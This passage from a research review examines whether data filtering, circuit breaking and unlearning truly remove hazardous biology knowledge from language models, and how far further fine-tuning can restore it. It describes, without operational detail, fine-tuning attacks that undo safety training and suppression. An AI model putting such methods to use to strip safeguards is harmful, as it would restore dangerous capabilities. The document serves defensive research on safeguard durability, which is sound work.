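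A document was suspect if it contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strongest filter removed all suspect documents, about 8% of the pretraining data and 9% of the data in a later training phase. In that later phase, a weaker filter removed only the suspect documents that a classifier labeled as being about the unwanted subject.

The test questions came from WMDP, where some answers can be guessed without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%, far above the 25% expected by chance. The team therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. In this format, the filtered models scored close to chance.

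The comparison models were trained on all the data and then given a safeguard called circuit breaking. This method adds small matrices and trains them to push the internal vectors for unwanted material away from their original directions while leaving other vectors unchanged. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering.

When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on biology texts related to the test questions, the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much training as models with existing safeguards withstood. Earlier safeguards could consistently be undone in several hundred steps or fewer. Even the longest of these attacks was brief compared with pretraining, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the tokens used in pretraining.

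This is what we would expect if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge. However, the filters were deliberately broad and may also have removed much harmless biology. If so, the filtered models learned slowly partly because they lacked background knowledge, and the comparison exaggerates how much specific knowledge survived in the other models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard useful text. Filtering individual tokens could in principle produce a control that differs less from the original model.

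O'Brien and colleagues avoided this weakness by training the models on Wikipedia articles instead of the biology texts. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. These articles could hardly have taught the answers, and any general improvement in answering questions should have helped the filtered models too. The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights of the models with circuit breaking before this training.

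This also supports Jain and colleagues' warning that people could accidentally remove a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

### Knowing something and being inclined to do it

Filtering pretraining data seems to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. A model could therefore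 pick up such a tendency quickly even if it had rarely seen examples.

If that is right, a tendency's quick return after retraining is weak evidence that it survived fine-tuning, because a control model that never learned the tendency might acquire it just as quickly. The GPT-2 experiments on toxic language are better evidence of survival because they reactivated particular vectors without retraining.

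A model can also use knowledge that was removed from its weights if someone supplies it in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology text when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. None of their defences resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

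The models tested are imperfect stand-ins for current ones because they received no instruction tuning and are less capable than other open models of their size. The tests also covered factual questions rather than practical tasks.

### When the old knowledge stays away

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a longer-lasting unlearning method, whose effects did not reverse when the models trained further on material they were supposed to retain. The tests covered three language models with 3 to 9 billion weights and used several kinds of questions about the forgotten facts, including indirect ones.

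The result contrasts with circuit breaking, which failed after training on unrelated text, but the two tests are not equally demanding. If a model already trained on the retained material during unlearning, further training on it may do little to weaken the suppression. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger did, would show more clearly whether the model still has the knowledge.

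*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested its method, DareU, by retraining Llama 2 on the forgotten facts, which came from TOFU, a benchmark of invented information. Models treated with any of three older methods quickly recovered the facts. The DareU model was more resistant to relearning, but less so than a model retrained without the facts. The model can't have learned these invented facts in ordinary pretraining, so, as in the birthday experiment, success at removing them may overstate how well a method would remove pretrained knowledge.

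The length of fine-tuning may matter as much as the method. Luo and colleagues stopped fine-tuning on the restricted grammar at various points and retrained the network on the full grammar, where the omitted rules should account for half of the choices. They counted how many retraining steps the network needed to use those rules at least 45% of the time.

The longer the network had been fine-tuned, the more retraining it needed. For a long period of fine-tuning, it could relearn rules at three levels of the grammar much faster than a randomly initialised network could learn them. This advantage disappeared once the slower decay of its internal representations was complete.

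These networks eventually learned the suppressed rules no faster than a randomly initialised network, which is usually easy to beat, even though they had practised the remaining rules throughout. The experiment is strong evidence that a suppressed ability can disappear if fine-tuning continues for long enough, at least in a small model. Researchers have not yet established how long this would take in a large model, or whether ordinary safety training is nearly long enough to cause it.

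*Lost but not erased* (2026) uses a method that could help locate what remains of a suppressed ability. It studies speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, much like children adopted into a new country, and measures how many training steps a model needs to regain a given accuracy in its first language. To find which layers help a model relearn faster, the researchers swap layers between it and a comparison model, train the combined models on the second language so that the parts adjust to each other, and repeat the test. If the advantage moves with certain layers, those layers probably hold traces of the first language. The same test could be applied to a language model after safety training if a suitable comparison model exists.

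### Toy predictions that remain untested

Training either a toy or a large model to give different answers often leaves its old knowledge or skill easy to restore. But the toy experiments lead to more specific predictions, which these studies of large models were not designed to test.

In the counting models, the old ability returned sooner when the *new* task had been common in pretraining. An equivalent test for a language model would vary the number of pretraining examples of refusals, or of whatever other behaviour is supposed to replace the old one. Researchers could count such examples in a fully open model's training data, but a proper test would require several pretraining runs with different amounts.

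The toy results also predict that an old ability will survive better if the new task can reuse it. Of the story experiments, mix and match comes closest to testing this, because it links a request for a twist to a different feature that the model had already learned. But there are too few stories per cell to show whether this protected the old ability more than the other two methods did.

None of the large-model studies shows that the suppression is confined to a few neurons, as it was in some counting models. LoRA's success shows that a simple change can restore knowledge, but such a change can still affect every neuron in a layer. One could apply the pruning test to an unlearned model and check whether removing a few neurons restores facts that were not used to choose those neurons.

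The most important gap is that the large-model experiments mainly measure whether knowledge returns after unlearning, while safety fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to refuse questions whose answers it may still know. Researchers could test refusal directly by taking a filtered and an unfiltered model released by O'Brien and colleagues, training both to refuse the same questions, and then fine-tuning both on unrelated text to weaken the refusals. If both models then answer but only the unfiltered one answers correctly, this last fine-tuning will have restored the willingness to answer in both, and the correct answers will have come from knowledge that survived the refusal training.
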